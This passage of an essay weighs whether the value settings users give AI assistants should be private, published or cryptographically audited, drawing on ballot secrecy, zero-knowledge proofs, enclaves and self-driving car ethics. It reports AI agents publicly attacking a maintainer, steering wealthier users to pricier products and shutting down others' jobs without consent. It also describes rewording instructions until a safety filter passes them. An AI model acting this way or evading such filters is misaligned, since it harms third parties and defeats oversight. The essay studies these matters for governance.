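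Disclosure harms users when it reveals their limits and weaknesses, such as a rent ceiling, a deadline for moving out, an illness, or an instruction to give in if the other person gets angry. Deleting the obvious lines may not be enough to hide them. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models access to invented users' profiles or emails and asked them to recommend flights, health insurance and graduate programmes. Eight of the models steered wealthier users towards more expensive options when the requests were identical, and models could infer wealth from emails unrelated to the request. Hiding details of employment did not prevent this and sometimes made it worse. These were the users' own assistants, but a seller's agent could presumably also infer wealth from a configuration that mentions private schools and a second home.

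A setting should not stay private just because disclosing it would harm the user. A buyer would lose by revealing the most they will pay, and a landlord would lose by revealing an instruction to mark down applicants from a certain part of town. But the seller could use the buyer's limit only to take more of the buyer's money, while an applicant who learned of the landlord's instruction could challenge an unfair refusal.

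The two kinds of argument for disclosure therefore support different rules. Users who gain from showing a commitment will often do so voluntarily, and need only a way to make it believable. A landlord who has given an assistant a hostile instruction will not volunteer it. Only something like Mill's argument, that people under someone's power have a claim to see how that person uses it, could justify requiring the landlord to disclose the instruction.

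### What should happen if settings are open

If Mill is right, disclosure will lead users to give fewer instructions that nobody could decently defend, such as "lie if you have to", even when the readers are biased or ignorant. On Brennan and Pettit's argument, the mix of readers also matters. Users who expect readers with conflicting views should choose settings they can give reasons for, while those who expect a single reader or a like-minded group have more reason to choose whatever those readers want to see. Researchers could test this by adding a group to the experiment suggested earlier for private settings, with a politically mixed panel as its readers, and asking all participants to justify their choices. If users facing the panel merely write what they think it will like, as users facing a manager might, that would seriously weaken the argument from having to defend a choice.

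According to the cooperation argument, assistants will bluff less when each can read the other's commitments, but this benefit will shrink if users can secretly run different instructions. People who see others exploit their unconditional kindness may also change "be generous" to "be generous to those who are generous to us". Open settings could therefore make assistants more reliable but less charitable partners.

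Buyers whose limits are visible will probably pay more, especially when they face agents trained for profit. They may respond by understating their limits. Suppose the bicycle buyer, who would pay up to 100, writes 75 in the settings to look tough. This works against a seller who will accept 60. But if the next seller won't go below 85, the buyer's assistant will follow its instructions and walk away from a deal that would have given the two sides a combined gain of 15.

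## The case for auditing settings without publishing them

In an election, nobody can look up how a neighbour voted, but observers can watch officials count the ballots and ask for a recount. An auditable regime would treat settings similarly, so a tenant could prove that their assistant was set to be honest without revealing the most rent they would pay. A landlord who had told an assistant to mark down applicants from a certain part of town could no longer protect that instruction just by keeping quiet.

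### How voters can check a secret count

End-to-end verifiability is a set of techniques that let people check an electronic election without trusting the officials or the software. *End-to-end verifiability* (Benaloh, Rivest and colleagues, 2014) introduces them through simpler designs that fail. If officials published every voter's name next to their vote, voters could check their own entries and anyone could add up the total, but nobody would have any privacy. Using pseudonyms would give voters some privacy, but a boss could make them reveal theirs. Dishonest officials could also give the same pseudonym to several people likely to vote the same way. Each of them would find what looked like their own vote, when they were all looking at the same entry.

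Modern systems instead publish each voter's name beside an encrypted vote, which allows three checks:

1. Cast as intended: the voter checks that the encrypted vote contains the choice they made.
2. Recorded as cast: the voter finds the same encrypted vote on the public list.
3. Counted as recorded: anyone can check that the announced total matches the encrypted votes on the list.

The last check is possible because some kinds of encryption let people add numbers that are still encrypted. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (Keeler and Smyth, 2026) gives the example of a two-candidate race in which each voter encrypts a 0 or a 1. Officials combine all the encrypted votes into an encrypted total, decrypt only that total, and publish a proof that they did so correctly.

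Verification and secrecy conflict in the first check. Encryption mixes a random number into each vote so that two votes for the same candidate look different. If the machine gave voters this number, they could confirm what their encrypted vote contained, but they could also use the number as a receipt to prove their vote to a boss or a vote buyer. A receipt-free system prevents voters from proving to anyone else how they voted, but *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* (2026) points out that this makes it hard to convince the voters themselves of what their encrypted vote contains.

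One solution is the Benaloh challenge. Once the machine has encrypted a vote, the voter can either cast it or challenge it. If the voter challenges it, the machine reveals the random number, the voter checks the contents, and that ballot is discarded, so the voter has to start again. The machine cannot predict which votes people will challenge. If it alters one vote in a hundred and 200 voters challenge at random, the chance that at least one of them catches it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. With 500 challenges it is over 99%. The machine never reveals the number for the vote that counts, so the voter can use the masked copy they take home for the second check, but cannot use it to show a boss how they voted.

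These checks carry over to settings fairly directly:

| Check in an election | Equivalent for settings | Who does it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cast as intended | The system stored the value the user picked | The user |
| Recorded as cast | The assistant is running with the stored value | The user |
| Counted as recorded | Stored values are within the permitted limits, and any published totals match them | An auditor |

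Settings cannot be as receipt-free as a ballot. A voter marks a ballot once, alone in a booth, but users must be able to reopen their settings to correct mistakes, and a partner or manager can look on when they do. A good design can at least avoid giving users any proof of their settings stronger than a screenshot.

### One setting, step by step

A tenant might set how hard an assistant may press the other side in a negotiation, on a scale from 0 to 10. If a regulator permits 0 to 7 and the tenant picks 6, the auditor should be able to confirm that the tenant is within the limit without learning the number.

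The system first stores a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the value without revealing it. In the common Pedersen scheme, the system picks a secret random number and combines it with the setting. With toy numbers, if the setting is 6 and the random number is 4, it calculates 2⁶ × 3⁴ = 5,184, divides by 23 and stores the remainder, which is 9. Anyone who sees the 9 learns nothing about the setting, because each of the eleven slider positions gives 9 with some random number. For example, a setting of 2 gives 9 with a random number of 10. With numbers this small, the tenant could find that match and later claim to have picked 2. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to find a second match.

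The system then proves that the hidden value is in range. The numbers from 0 to 7 are exactly those that fit in three binary digits, and 6 is written as 110, or 4 + 2 + 0. The system makes a separate commitment to each digit. In the toy example, the commitments could be 6, 18 and 2. The auditor calculates 6⁴ × 18² × 2, divides by 23 and again gets a remainder of 9, which shows that the three digits make up the stored value.

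The system must also prove that each digit is 0 or 1 without revealing which. It does this by answering a random challenge about both possibilities. It can choose part of the challenge itself, which lets it fake an answer about the false possibility, but it can answer the rest only if the other possibility is true. A tenant who had picked 8 would need a fourth digit or would have to pass off a 2 as a 0 or 1. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, tried to pass off a 2 this way 2,000 times, and the checker rejected every attempt.

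For other limits, such as 5, the system also proves that 5 minus the setting is not negative. Gopalakrishna used this method to show that a client's $7.35 million order was under a $10 million cap without revealing the amount. For numbers of up to eight binary digits, a faster method took 1.9 milliseconds to produce a proof and less than half a millisecond to check it, so computing time is no obstacle to this step.

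But the tenant could commit to 6 and run an assistant set to 10. Attestation is meant to prevent this. The assistant's program runs in an enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The enclave computes and signs a fingerprint of the program. If the program's published code loads only the committed value, the signature shows that the assistant received that value.

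Gopalakrishna links the two proofs by putting a fingerprint of the commitment in the signed statement and a fingerprint of the statement in the range proof. Both also include a one-time number, so nobody can reuse last month's proof or combine a range proof about one setting with a signed statement about another. So far the procedure has run only with a software stand-in for the enclave, which shows that the procedure works but not that it is secure.

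Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, ran OpenClaw agents in enclaves rented from Amazon. They proved that a public safety filter had checked an agent's reply, while keeping the agent's instructions private. Their checks caught every simulated attack, including changes to the filter's code and to the reply. The enclave made the filters and replies 25% to 38% slower and needed a server costing 19 cents an hour, when one costing a cent an hour would normally be enough.

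A tenant who had the random number could prove to anyone that the setting was 6, much more convincingly than with a screenshot. The program should therefore keep the number inside the enclave and reveal it only for test commitments, as in a Benaloh challenge. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), which is about checking agents' outputs, describes a further protection. It ties each proof to one auditor's key, so that nobody else, including a boss who demands a copy, can tell a genuine proof from a fabricated one.

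### What the auditor learns, and whom everyone must trust

The auditor learns that the setting is between 0 and 7, which program loaded it and when the check took place. Frequent checks can also reveal when somebody is negotiating. An auditor who is allowed to choose new limits can work out the exact setting. If the tenant cannot prove that it is at most 5 but can prove that it is at most 6, it must be 6. The rules therefore have to restrict which questions an auditor may ask, as well as which answers it may publish.

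If proofs were optional, tenants would face the same pressure as under voluntary disclosure, because landlords would come to distrust anyone who refused to prove that their setting was, say, 3 or less. A single limit that binds everyone avoids this, because every lawful user has the same certificate.

Nobody has to trust the auditor with the setting, because the auditor never has it. But somebody competent must have read the published code, and everyone must trust the company that makes or runs the enclave and whoever sets the limit. Gopalakrishna has a governance team sign each limit so that an agent cannot register a looser one for itself. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, the language model ran outside the enclave on another company's servers. An attestation of this kind shows what the program sent to the model, but people have to trust the model company's account of what happened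 next.

Running the model inside the enclave would close that gap, but it would cost more. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) did this to run safety tests on a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The auditor and the provider each loaded encrypted material into the enclave, so neither had to show it to the other. This cost about 22 times as much as running the model on an ordinary graphics chip, though they expect that enclaves on graphics chips could reduce that to about five times. Even then, an attestation would show only that the model had received the setting, not that it behaves accordingly.

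Most value settings are also written as sentences, and a range proof cannot show that a paragraph is free of malice. A checking program could read the tenant's instructions inside the enclave and release only a pass or a fail, but it would make mistakes. Llama Guard 3, one of the filters that Jin and colleagues used, caught 54% of unsafe messages in their test, and 41% of the messages it flagged were safe. The filter also has to be public for others to verify it, so users could test it privately, rewording "lie if you have to" until a version such as "be flexible about details" passed. Jin and colleagues warn that proving a filter ran does not prove safety. For now, the full design suits sliders, menus and fixed prohibitions much better than prose.

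### Counting without knowing who

A regulator may want to know how many tenants let their assistants bluff, but not which ones. Randomised response, a survey method from 1965, can estimate the number without collecting a reliable answer from any individual. *Production of Categorical Data Verifying Differential Privacy* (2022) describes a version in which each user's device tosses a virtual coin. If the coin lands tails, the device answers truthfully. If it lands heads, the device tosses again and answers yes for heads and no for tails, whatever the setting is.

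Suppose 1,000 devices take part and 40% of them say yes. About half answered at random, and half of those said yes, so chance accounts for 25 of the 40 percentage points. The other 15 points come from the half who told the truth:

true share = (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.30

So about 30% of the assistants have permission to bluff. The standard error is √(0.40 × 0.60 / 1,000) / 0.5, or about 3 percentage points, so the 95% range is roughly 24% to 36%. If everyone had answered truthfully, the standard error would have been about 1.4 points. To match that precision with the coin tosses, the regulator would need nearly 4,600 users.

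A single answer reveals only a little about a user, who can always attribute a yes to the coin. A device answers yes 75% of the time if its user allows bluffing and 25% of the time otherwise. A yes therefore triples the odds that the user allows bluffing, and a no divides them by three. If the regulator starts from the 30% average, a yes raises the probability for that user to 56% and a no lowers it to 12.5%.

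This protection weakens if the regulator keeps asking the same question. Two yes answers from fresh coin tosses multiply the odds by nine, and ten would multiply them by 59,049. A device should therefore toss its coins once for each question and repeat the same answer until the setting changes.

Rare settings are also hard to count this way. If only 1% of users tell their assistants to lie, a survey of 1,000 users could not distinguish that from zero, because the standard error would be nearly 3 percentage points. With a million users, the error would fall below a tenth of a point, so the method suits large providers better than a single employer. It depends on software that follows the procedure, since a modified app could report "no" every time.

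*Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* describes a related method that Apple already uses. Apple polls randomly chosen devices, whose owners have agreed to share data, to find out whether a particular prompt fragment has appeared on them. Each device sends back a deliberately unreliable signal.

In *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*, Han and Hashimoto (2026) apply the same idea to AI-written text. They put a statistical mark in each text that is too weak to identify any one text reliably but strong enough to estimate what share of a large collection came from a model. In one test, with slightly stronger privacy than the coin tosses give, the estimate was typically off by about 4 percentage points. They were responding partly to users who paraphrase their text to remove stronger marks. Users who would evade an audit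 of their own settings might likewise accept one that only estimates how common each setting is.

### Records that stay sealed until something goes wrong

British elections use a simpler kind of audit. According to *Ballot secrecy* (2006), a factsheet from the UK's elections regulator, the Electoral Commission, every ballot paper has a number, and officials record it beside the voter's own number on a separate list. After the count they seal the ballots and the list, and a year later they destroy them. Until then, an investigator with both could find out how somebody voted, so this is not a secret ballot as defined earlier.

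The conditions for tracing a vote are narrow, however. *Disposal of Documents* (2023), part of the UK's parliamentary election rules, requires an order from the House of Commons or a court to open the packets. The ordinary courts need evidence on oath that the order is necessary for a prosecution or a challenge to the result. Even then, officials must take care not to reveal how anyone voted until a court has declared that person's vote invalid. The Electoral Commission reported in 2006 that nobody had used the full tracing procedure at a parliamentary election since 1911, though it had occasionally been needed at local elections.

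A provider could similarly keep an encrypted copy of each configuration and open it only after an incident. If such a copy had existed in February, when an OpenClaw agent attacked a software maintainer, a court could have read the character file as it stood that day. Sealed records also work for settings written in prose, because people read them. But someone has to complain before a record is opened, so sealed records would do little for the applicant who doesn't know that an assistant ranked them last. Checking settings against fixed limits in advance, or inspecting them at random, would help more.

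Someone must also hold the keys that open the records. Keeler and Smyth describe splitting a key among five trustees so that it takes any three of them to open a record. Strict requirements can make records impossible to open, however. Schneier reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that an association of cryptographers had to annul its 2025 election because it needed all three trustees' keys and one trustee had lost his. Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026) reports that in March 2026 officials could not open 2,048 electronic votes in time for the count because none of their three USB keys worked.

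### Asking twice, in the open and in secret

In *Open-Secret Voting*, a 2010 draft, the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule considers combining open and secret voting. The idea comes from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who suggested that an assembly that may be under hidden pressure should vote openly and then again in secret. Bentham cited a Polish council under Russian influence that rejected a proposal by 148 to 114 in an open vote and then passed it by 140 to 122 in a secret one. He took the secret result to be what the council really wanted.

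Vermeule thinks this assumes too much. In 1964, the congress of the Universal Postal Union voted openly to exclude South Africa over apartheid, by 58 to 30 with 26 abstentions, and then narrowly rejected the exclusion in a secret vote. Mill's followers could say the open vote was better because delegates had to be ready to defend it. And if only the secret vote counts, members may use the open one to posture. Vermeule would treat the two votes as a first and second opinion, taken in either order or at the same time. He thinks this works best when a group gives advice on a question of judgement, because then nobody has to decide which result wins.

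Vermeule's procedure fits individual settings poorly. A user with one public configuration and one private one would need a rule about which the assistant obeys, and if it obeyed the private one, the public one would have no effect. The procedure is more useful for deciding on the limit. A panel advising a regulator on whether assistants may go up to 7 could vote in secret, discuss the result and then vote openly. The University of Michigan's law faculty does this when it decides whether to give a colleague tenure, and members sometimes learn from the secret vote that there is opposition nobody had voiced.

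### Captured auditors, wider limits and tempting records

The companies that auditors inspect may also pay them or hire them later. Secrecy would make this conflict of interest worse if it covered the auditors as well as the users. Vermeule describes how figure skating made judges' marks anonymous after a scandal at the 2002 Olympics, to reduce national bias and vote-trading. The advantage of having a judge from one's own country then grew, probably because the public could no longer monitor the judges. An auditor's name, methods and overall results should therefore be public even when the settings are not.

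Cryptography can limit how much a captured auditor can cheat. Schnabl and colleagues publish each test result in a public log with a signed record of the model and the test that produced it, so an auditor cannot later change a fail to a pass. Benaloh and colleagues want voters to be able to choose whose software they trust to check an election, and users could have the same choice for audits. But none of this helps if the test is too easy for any assistant to fail, because a captured auditor could then truthfully certify that they all passed.

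The opposite danger is that the limits grow to cover more of what users believe. A system that can prove that a configuration contains no permission to lie can just as easily prove that it contains no support for a banned party, and the mathematics does not restrict which of these a government may ask about. Access can widen too. In 2022 Britain introduced another sealed election record, a list of people refused a ballot paper. The law allowed regulations to let local officials open this list, whereas opening a sealed ballot still requires an order from a court or the Commons. Limits on settings would be safer if changing them required a public vote and if they could cover only conduct towards other people, such as deception.

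Stored records also attract people who want to use them for other purposes. *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018) recalls that during the Second World War the US Census Bureau gave the Army local data for interning Japanese Americans and gave the Secret Service the individual records of those living in Washington, DC. The law now forbids such disclosures. In Britain, the civil liberties group Liberty argued in 1997 that the country should give up numbered ballots because state agencies might abuse them. A parliamentary committee agreed the following year, but the Electoral Reform Society wanted to keep the numbers because they had exposed fraud in local elections, and Parliament kept them.

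This objection is strongest against sealed records, which contain everything. Anyone who copies an encrypted configuration today can wait for a key to leak, or for a quantum computer that breaks the older kinds of encryption. A Pedersen commitment is safer because no amount of computing power can recover the setting from it without the random number. Randomised answers are safer still, because the regulator never receives reliable information about any one person. Sealed records should therefore be used only for assistants that have power over many people, and destroyed after a fixed period. Legal limits on what regulators can demand matter as much as the design.

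### What should happen if settings are auditable

If audits protect privacy as well as their supporters hope, a limit should affect only users who would otherwise exceed it. Researchers could test this by adding a group to the experiment suggested earlier, with a slider that an auditor checks against a limit of 7. Users who would privately choose 8, 9 or 10 should choose 7, and everyone else should choose as they would in private. If people who would privately choose 5 or 6 also move down, they probably don't believe that the auditor sees only a pass or a fail. That would count against the auditable regime even if its mathematics were perfect, because feeling watched would still change what users choose.

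Users would probably also move more instructions from their settings into chat if audits identified them than if their settings were only counted anonymously. Researchers could test this by comparing the two approaches.

In negotiations, an audited promise of honesty should reduce bluffing about as much as publishing the settings does, without revealing the user's limit. In the bicycle example from the previous section, the price should stay near 80 when the seller can verify only that the buyer's assistant won't lie, and rise towards 100 when the seller can read the whole configuration. If the price rises in both cases, sellers are probably asking the assistant for the buyer's limit and getting an honest answer, so the promise would need to let the assistant decline to answer.

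## Whether setting an assistant's values is like casting a vote

Mill, Lever, and Brennan and Pettit were all writing about elections, so their reasoning applies to AI assistants only to the extent that choosing a setting resembles voting. The case for privacy is stronger if a setting is as harmless as one citizen's vote, while the case for disclosure is stronger if it is more like a vote in parliament. Citizens' votes, parliamentary votes and settings differ on five features.

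| Feature | A citizen's vote | A representative's vote | A value setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power over others | A tiny share of power over everyone | A much larger share of the same power | None in a private chat, a great deal when an assistant ranks 400 applicants |
| Chance of deciding the outcome | Almost zero | Small but real, and high in a close division | Usually high, within the provider's and deployer's limits |
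| Duration | Fixed until the next election | Until someone changes the law | Until the user edits it |
| Added into one result | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Visible in later conduct | No | Already on the public record | Partly |

A user can correct a bad setting in a minute, while a voter has to wait years to correct a bad vote. But an assistant that sends 40 emails a week applies its user's instructions about 2,000 times a year, possibly long after the user has forgotten writing them.

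An assistant's later conduct limits how private its settings can be. Nothing a voter does after an election proves how they voted, but a landlord who sees an assistant turn down a rent of $1,500 and accept $1,450 has, without reading any settings, a fair idea of the most the tenant will pay.

### A choice that takes effect

Setting an assistant's values differs from voting most in how likely a person is to decide the outcome. Brennan and Pettit doubted that secret votes express what voters want, which they define as the choice each voter would make if they alone picked the winner. A user configuring an assistant comes much closer to deciding alone than any voter does.

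In their example, voting for the more profitable candidate was worth about a dollar. Suppose a tenant considers telling an assistant to bargain hard, which has a one in four chance of saving $50 a month over a two-year lease. The instruction is worth $1,200 × ¼, or $300. If the tenant's friends dislike hard bargaining, their approval has to be worth more than $300 to the tenant to change the setting, whereas approval worth just over a dollar could change the vote. Approval worth $20 outweighs the expected saving only when the instruction has less than a 1 in 60 chance of producing the saving.

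So their doubt about secret votes mostly doesn't apply to private settings. By the same arithmetic, making settings visible would probably change fewer of them than making votes visible would. But each change would cost more, since a voter who gives in to friends loses a dollar and the tenant loses $300.

Experiments on voting give some reason not to rely too heavily on this arithmetic. Morton and Tyran (2012), in *Ethical versus Selfish Motivations and Turnout in Small and Large Electorates*, ran elections for small sums of money among groups of between 6 and 600 people. In some elections, one group of voters earned 19 kroner if their own party won and 15 if it lost, while the remaining voters earned 5 kroner if that party won and at least 15 if it lost. Between 9% and 15% of the first group voted for the other party, giving up a little to help others a lot. If people vote generously because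 a single vote is unlikely to change what they earn, that share should have risen in the larger groups, but it didn't. An earlier experiment by Feddersen and colleagues, however, found that generous voting increased as votes became less likely to decide the result.

Most voters in Morton and Tyran's experiment chose the party that paid them more, even when their vote was very unlikely to affect the result. Secret votes may therefore be more sincere than the one-dollar example implies. However, Brennan and Pettit worry that people vote to win their friends' approval, and voters in a virtual laboratory have few friends to impress.

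Lever points out that Brennan and Pettit never apply the argument to their own proposal that voters should have to defend their choices. If one vote changes nothing, it is hard to see what the voter has to answer for. A landlord can't use this defence, because a single instruction in the landlord's settings may be the only reason an applicant has nowhere to live. Mill's concern with power over others therefore applies more strongly to some settings than to votes, and not at all to settings that affect only the user.

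### From emoji to public attacks

Tone in a private chat is the easiest case. A user who asks for fewer emoji and blunter answers fully decides the assistant's tone, can change it at any time and affects nobody else. Few people would call this a moral choice.

Moral advice is more serious. Someone caring for a mother with dementia might write, "Advise me as a Catholic priest would", and then ask whether to move her into a nursing home. The answer could change the mother's life, but the carer still has to decide, and relatives can object to the decision without knowing who or what advised it. Choosing this setting is most like choosing whom to confide in. If the carer does whatever the assistant suggests, the instruction has more influence than this comparison allows, but nobody could tell that from the settings, which contain the request for advice and not what the carer does with it.

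An agent that bargains acts directly on somebody else, but the other side can normally refuse, which a citizen can't do with a law. Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, uses Kant's rule against treating people merely as means to explain why being able to refuse matters. Ordering a pizza uses the delivery driver as a means, but the driver has agreed to the job. A landlord who accepts a low rent after a tough negotiation has agreed in the same way. A landlord who accepts it because the assistant invented a rival offer hasn't, since being able to refuse only protects people who know what they are refusing. A rent ceiling is therefore different from permission to lie, even though both may appear in the same paragraph of a configuration. A landlord's rule for sorting applicants is different from both, because applicants who don't know the rule can't bargain over it.

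People whom an agent attacks in public have no chance to refuse. A user who writes "Hit back publicly at anyone who rejects our work" needs no majority, and a single post can damage someone's reputation. The post remains even if the user later deletes the instruction. This setting is more powerful and decisive than a representative's vote, because a legislator who wants to harm somebody by passing a law has to persuade colleagues first.

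### A car that protects its owner

The longest-running debate about who should choose a machine's values concerns self-driving cars. A car may occasionally have to either swerve and kill its passenger or stay on course and kill pedestrians. According to Bracanović's summary of their argument, Gogoll and Müller think that letting owners choose which the car does would create a prisoner's dilemma.

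Suppose a million people each own a self-driving car, and 100 times a year one of the cars has to kill either its only passenger or three other people. Everyone is equally likely to be in any of these four positions. An owner's yearly risk of death, in chances per million, is then:

| | Other cars save the most lives | Other cars protect their passengers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner's car saves the most lives | 100 | 400 |
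| Owner's car protects its passenger | 0 | 300 |

The self-protective setting lowers an owner's risk by 100 in a million, whatever other owners choose. But if everyone picks it, everyone's risk is 300 in a million instead of 100. Gogoll and Müller expect that even owners willing to sacrifice themselves would eventually switch, once they saw others taking advantage of them. They conclude that the state should use a binding standard for manufacturers to impose a single ethics setting that minimises harm to everyone affected.

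The car's setting resembles a vote in that road safety depends on everybody's choices together, and one owner's choice adds only 0.0002 to the expected number of deaths a year. But the same choice completely decides what happens in the owner's own crash. Brennan and Pettit's voter gives up about a dollar by voting for the common good, while this owner gives up any chance of surviving it. Fear of what the neighbours think is unlikely to outweigh that, so a compulsory rule looks more promising than publicity. The rule would also remove most of the privacy problem, because an inspector would only have to check that each car complied.

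In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) would let the user choose a self-driving car's ethical setting. Their knob has an altruistic setting that favours other people, an egoistic one that favours the passenger and an impartial one that counts everyone equally. If the passenger is in no danger, the knob has no effect and the car minimises deaths.

Their main reason for giving the choice to the passenger is legal. Many legal systems excuse people who harm someone else to escape a serious danger to themselves, as long as the harm is proportionate. A human driver who harms someone by staying on course to survive may have this defence, but a programmer who made the same choice in advance was never in danger, so may not have it. Letting the passenger choose could restore the defence against criminal charges, though the passenger might still have to pay compensation.

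In a more detailed version, the knob gives the passenger's life a weight between 0 and 1, and a third party's life gets the rest. For each option, the car multiplies the endangered person's weight by their risk of death, then picks the option with the lower score. Suppose the passenger's weight is 0.6, swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and staying on course has a 90% chance of killing a pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and staying on course scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. With a weight of 0.95, the car would stay on course and kill a pedestrian for certain rather than expose its passenger to a 10% risk of death, because staying scores 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 and swerving scores 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this should be legal. They want the law to limit how far a setting can favor the passenger, and would hold a manufacturer liable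 for a knob that allowed illegal choices.

They also expect insurers to charge more for egoistic settings. This could weaken the prisoner's dilemma, but only if the surcharge were larger than what owners would pay to avoid that extra risk of 100 in a million. The insurer would also have to know the setting, so users could choose their own but not keep it private from the insurer. Since passengers can turn the knob between journeys, for instance when a child is in the car, the insurer would need a reliable record of its position at the moment of a crash.

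Public opinion is a problem for the mandatory rule. Contissa and colleagues cite surveys by Bonnefon and others in which people approved of cars that minimise deaths but would rather ride in one that protected them, and mostly opposed a law requiring cars to minimise deaths. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* reports surveys in Britain and Japan in which specifying any compulsory setting reduced the share of people willing to buy a driverless car. If these cars are much safer than human drivers, lost sales could lead to more deaths than selfish settings would. Suppose that, per million cars, human drivers cause 1,000 deaths a year, driverless cars set to minimise deaths cause 100, and driverless cars set to protect their owners cause 300. If 60% of people switch to driverless cars under a mandatory rule, there are 400 + 60 = 460 deaths. If owners can choose,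 and 80% switch and all of them protect themselves, there are 200 + 240 = 440.

People's answers about imaginary cars are weak evidence of what they would buy. But most Japanese respondents wanted the car to put pedestrians first, which counts against the assumption that owners will choose selfishly.

Bracanović rejects both positions and argues that cars should have no rule for choosing between lives. In his view, a personal setting lets owners use strangers merely as means to their own survival. A mandatory setting lets the state use people this way and takes a grave moral decision away from individuals, and he thinks a referendum in its favour wouldn't make it right. He cites a German government commission that also found it impermissible to sacrifice one person to save several. If he is right, nobody should offer the setting, so the question of who may see it doesn't arise.

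### Separate agents, shared resources

Most assistants will never have to make life-or-death decisions, but many already share budgets, calendars and bookings with other people's assistants. Although nobody counts these users' instructions like votes, the instructions can still combine into one result for the whole group.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this with five models in 77 scenarios. In each scenario, users wanted different things from a resource that couldn't satisfy them all. In one arrangement, a single agent, the coordinator, served everyone. In the others, each user had their own agent, and the agents either could or could not message one another. Each arrangement normally ran 20 times per scenario. The table gives results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, then Claude Sonnet 5.

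| Shared resource | What the score measures | One agent for everyone | One agent each, with messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overnight computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Queue for adding code before a deadline | Value of code added, as a share of the best possible | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Full clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% |

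In a fourth setting, agents placed group food orders or booked trips, and one user had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

Selfish values did not cause most of this. The agents had different requests from their users, but nobody had given them different value settings. Often they failed to act. When the groups sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Given the same user requests, OpenAI's and Alibaba's models shut down or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, while Opus 5 never did. So the study is good evidence that separate instructions can add up to a result nobody wanted, but it can't show how much worse selfish settings would make it.

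Its results also suggest that making settings visible would not be enough. In the group bookings, the agent that finalised the order had nearly always been sent the special request, but the message had reached its working context by then in only 47% to 67% of cases. Agents honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time when it had, depending on the model, and 19% to 36% of the time when it hadn't. A landlord's assistant could likewise have access to a tenant's published priorities and act before reading them.

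Giving every agent the same instructions worked better in the clinic. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to book urgent patients for the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call. The success rate rose to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5, well above the coordinator's scores. The instructions were a common rule, like Gogoll and Müller's mandatory setting, and nobody had to inspect anyone else's instructions for the rule to work.

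### Votes, offices and private thoughts

Settings resemble citizens' votes when each has a small effect on other people and the total effect is what matters. Instructions to avoid firms with bad labour records are like this, as are many claims on a shared budget. The car's settings are like this only in their effect on road safety as a whole. Outsiders mostly need to know the totals for such settings. If the total effect is harmful, a common rule will usually help more than publishing users' names.

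When a landlord tells an assistant how to rank applicants, or a user tells it how to post about named people, the instructions are closer to a representative's vote, because one person's choice can seriously affect others who have no say in it. The comparison is imperfect because representatives ask for their power, and the public reads their voting records partly to decide whether to remove them. An applicant can't vote a landlord out, so seeing the landlord's instructions would help only if the applicant could then complain to someone with the power to act.

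The settings a user chooses for an assistant's tone and moral advice belong in the same category as private thought. So do the limits and priorities a user sets for a negotiation, as long as the other side is free to walk away, but permission to deceive does not.

It is often impossible to tell from a setting's wording whether it is a private matter or affects other people. "Assume people are lying until they prove otherwise" is a private attitude in a chat about dating, but in an assistant that screens tenants it could keep someone from getting a home. A user who wrote it for dating advice may never think to remove it before having the assistant screen tenants. A rule about who can see a setting would therefore have to depend on what the assistant has the power to do.

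## Whether visible settings expose users to coercion

A rule that lets applicants read a landlord's settings might also let landlords, employers and partners read the settings of people who depend on them. Some of these readers could punish a user for a setting they dislike, and some might not need to make an explicit threat to get the user to change it.

### When a threat works

A person who faces a threat will generally give in when:

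perceived chance of discovery × loss threatened > worth of choosing freely

Suppose a café manager tells the staff that anyone whose assistant is helping to organise a union will lose shifts worth 100. One waiter has told an assistant to help, and keeping that instruction is worth 20 to the waiter. If the manager can read the settings, the waiter would lose 100 by keeping the instruction, so the waiter deletes it. If the waiter thinks the manager has only a 10% chance of finding out, the expected loss is 10, so the waiter keeps it. The waiter would delete it if that chance were above 20%.

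This assumes that the waiter believes the threat and can afford to gamble. Someone who could not pay the rent without those shifts would give in at a lower chance of discovery. Privacy protects the waiter by making discovery less likely, but employment law can also help by reducing the loss. If a tribunal would restore all but 15 of the lost pay, the waiter could keep the instruction even if the manager read every line.

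*Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson, 2006) explains where an employer's power to threaten comes from. A landlord who cannot see how hard farm workers work may pay them more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they fear losing the job. Economists call this extra pay a rent. Since the landlord is already paying it, the threat of taking it away can also make workers vote as they are told.

A simpler version of the model in *The Political Value of Land* (Baland and Robinson, 2011) assumes that the landlord always finds out how workers vote. Workers then obey him if their rent, the extra they earn on the estate compared with other jobs, is at least what a party would pay for their vote plus the value they put on voting for the party they prefer. Suppose a worker earns 120 on the estate and could earn 90 elsewhere, a party would pay 10 for the vote, and voting freely is worth 15 to the worker.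 The rent of 30 exceeds 25, so the worker obeys. If other jobs paid 100, the rent would be 20 and the worker would refuse.

### What Chile's landlords lost in 1958

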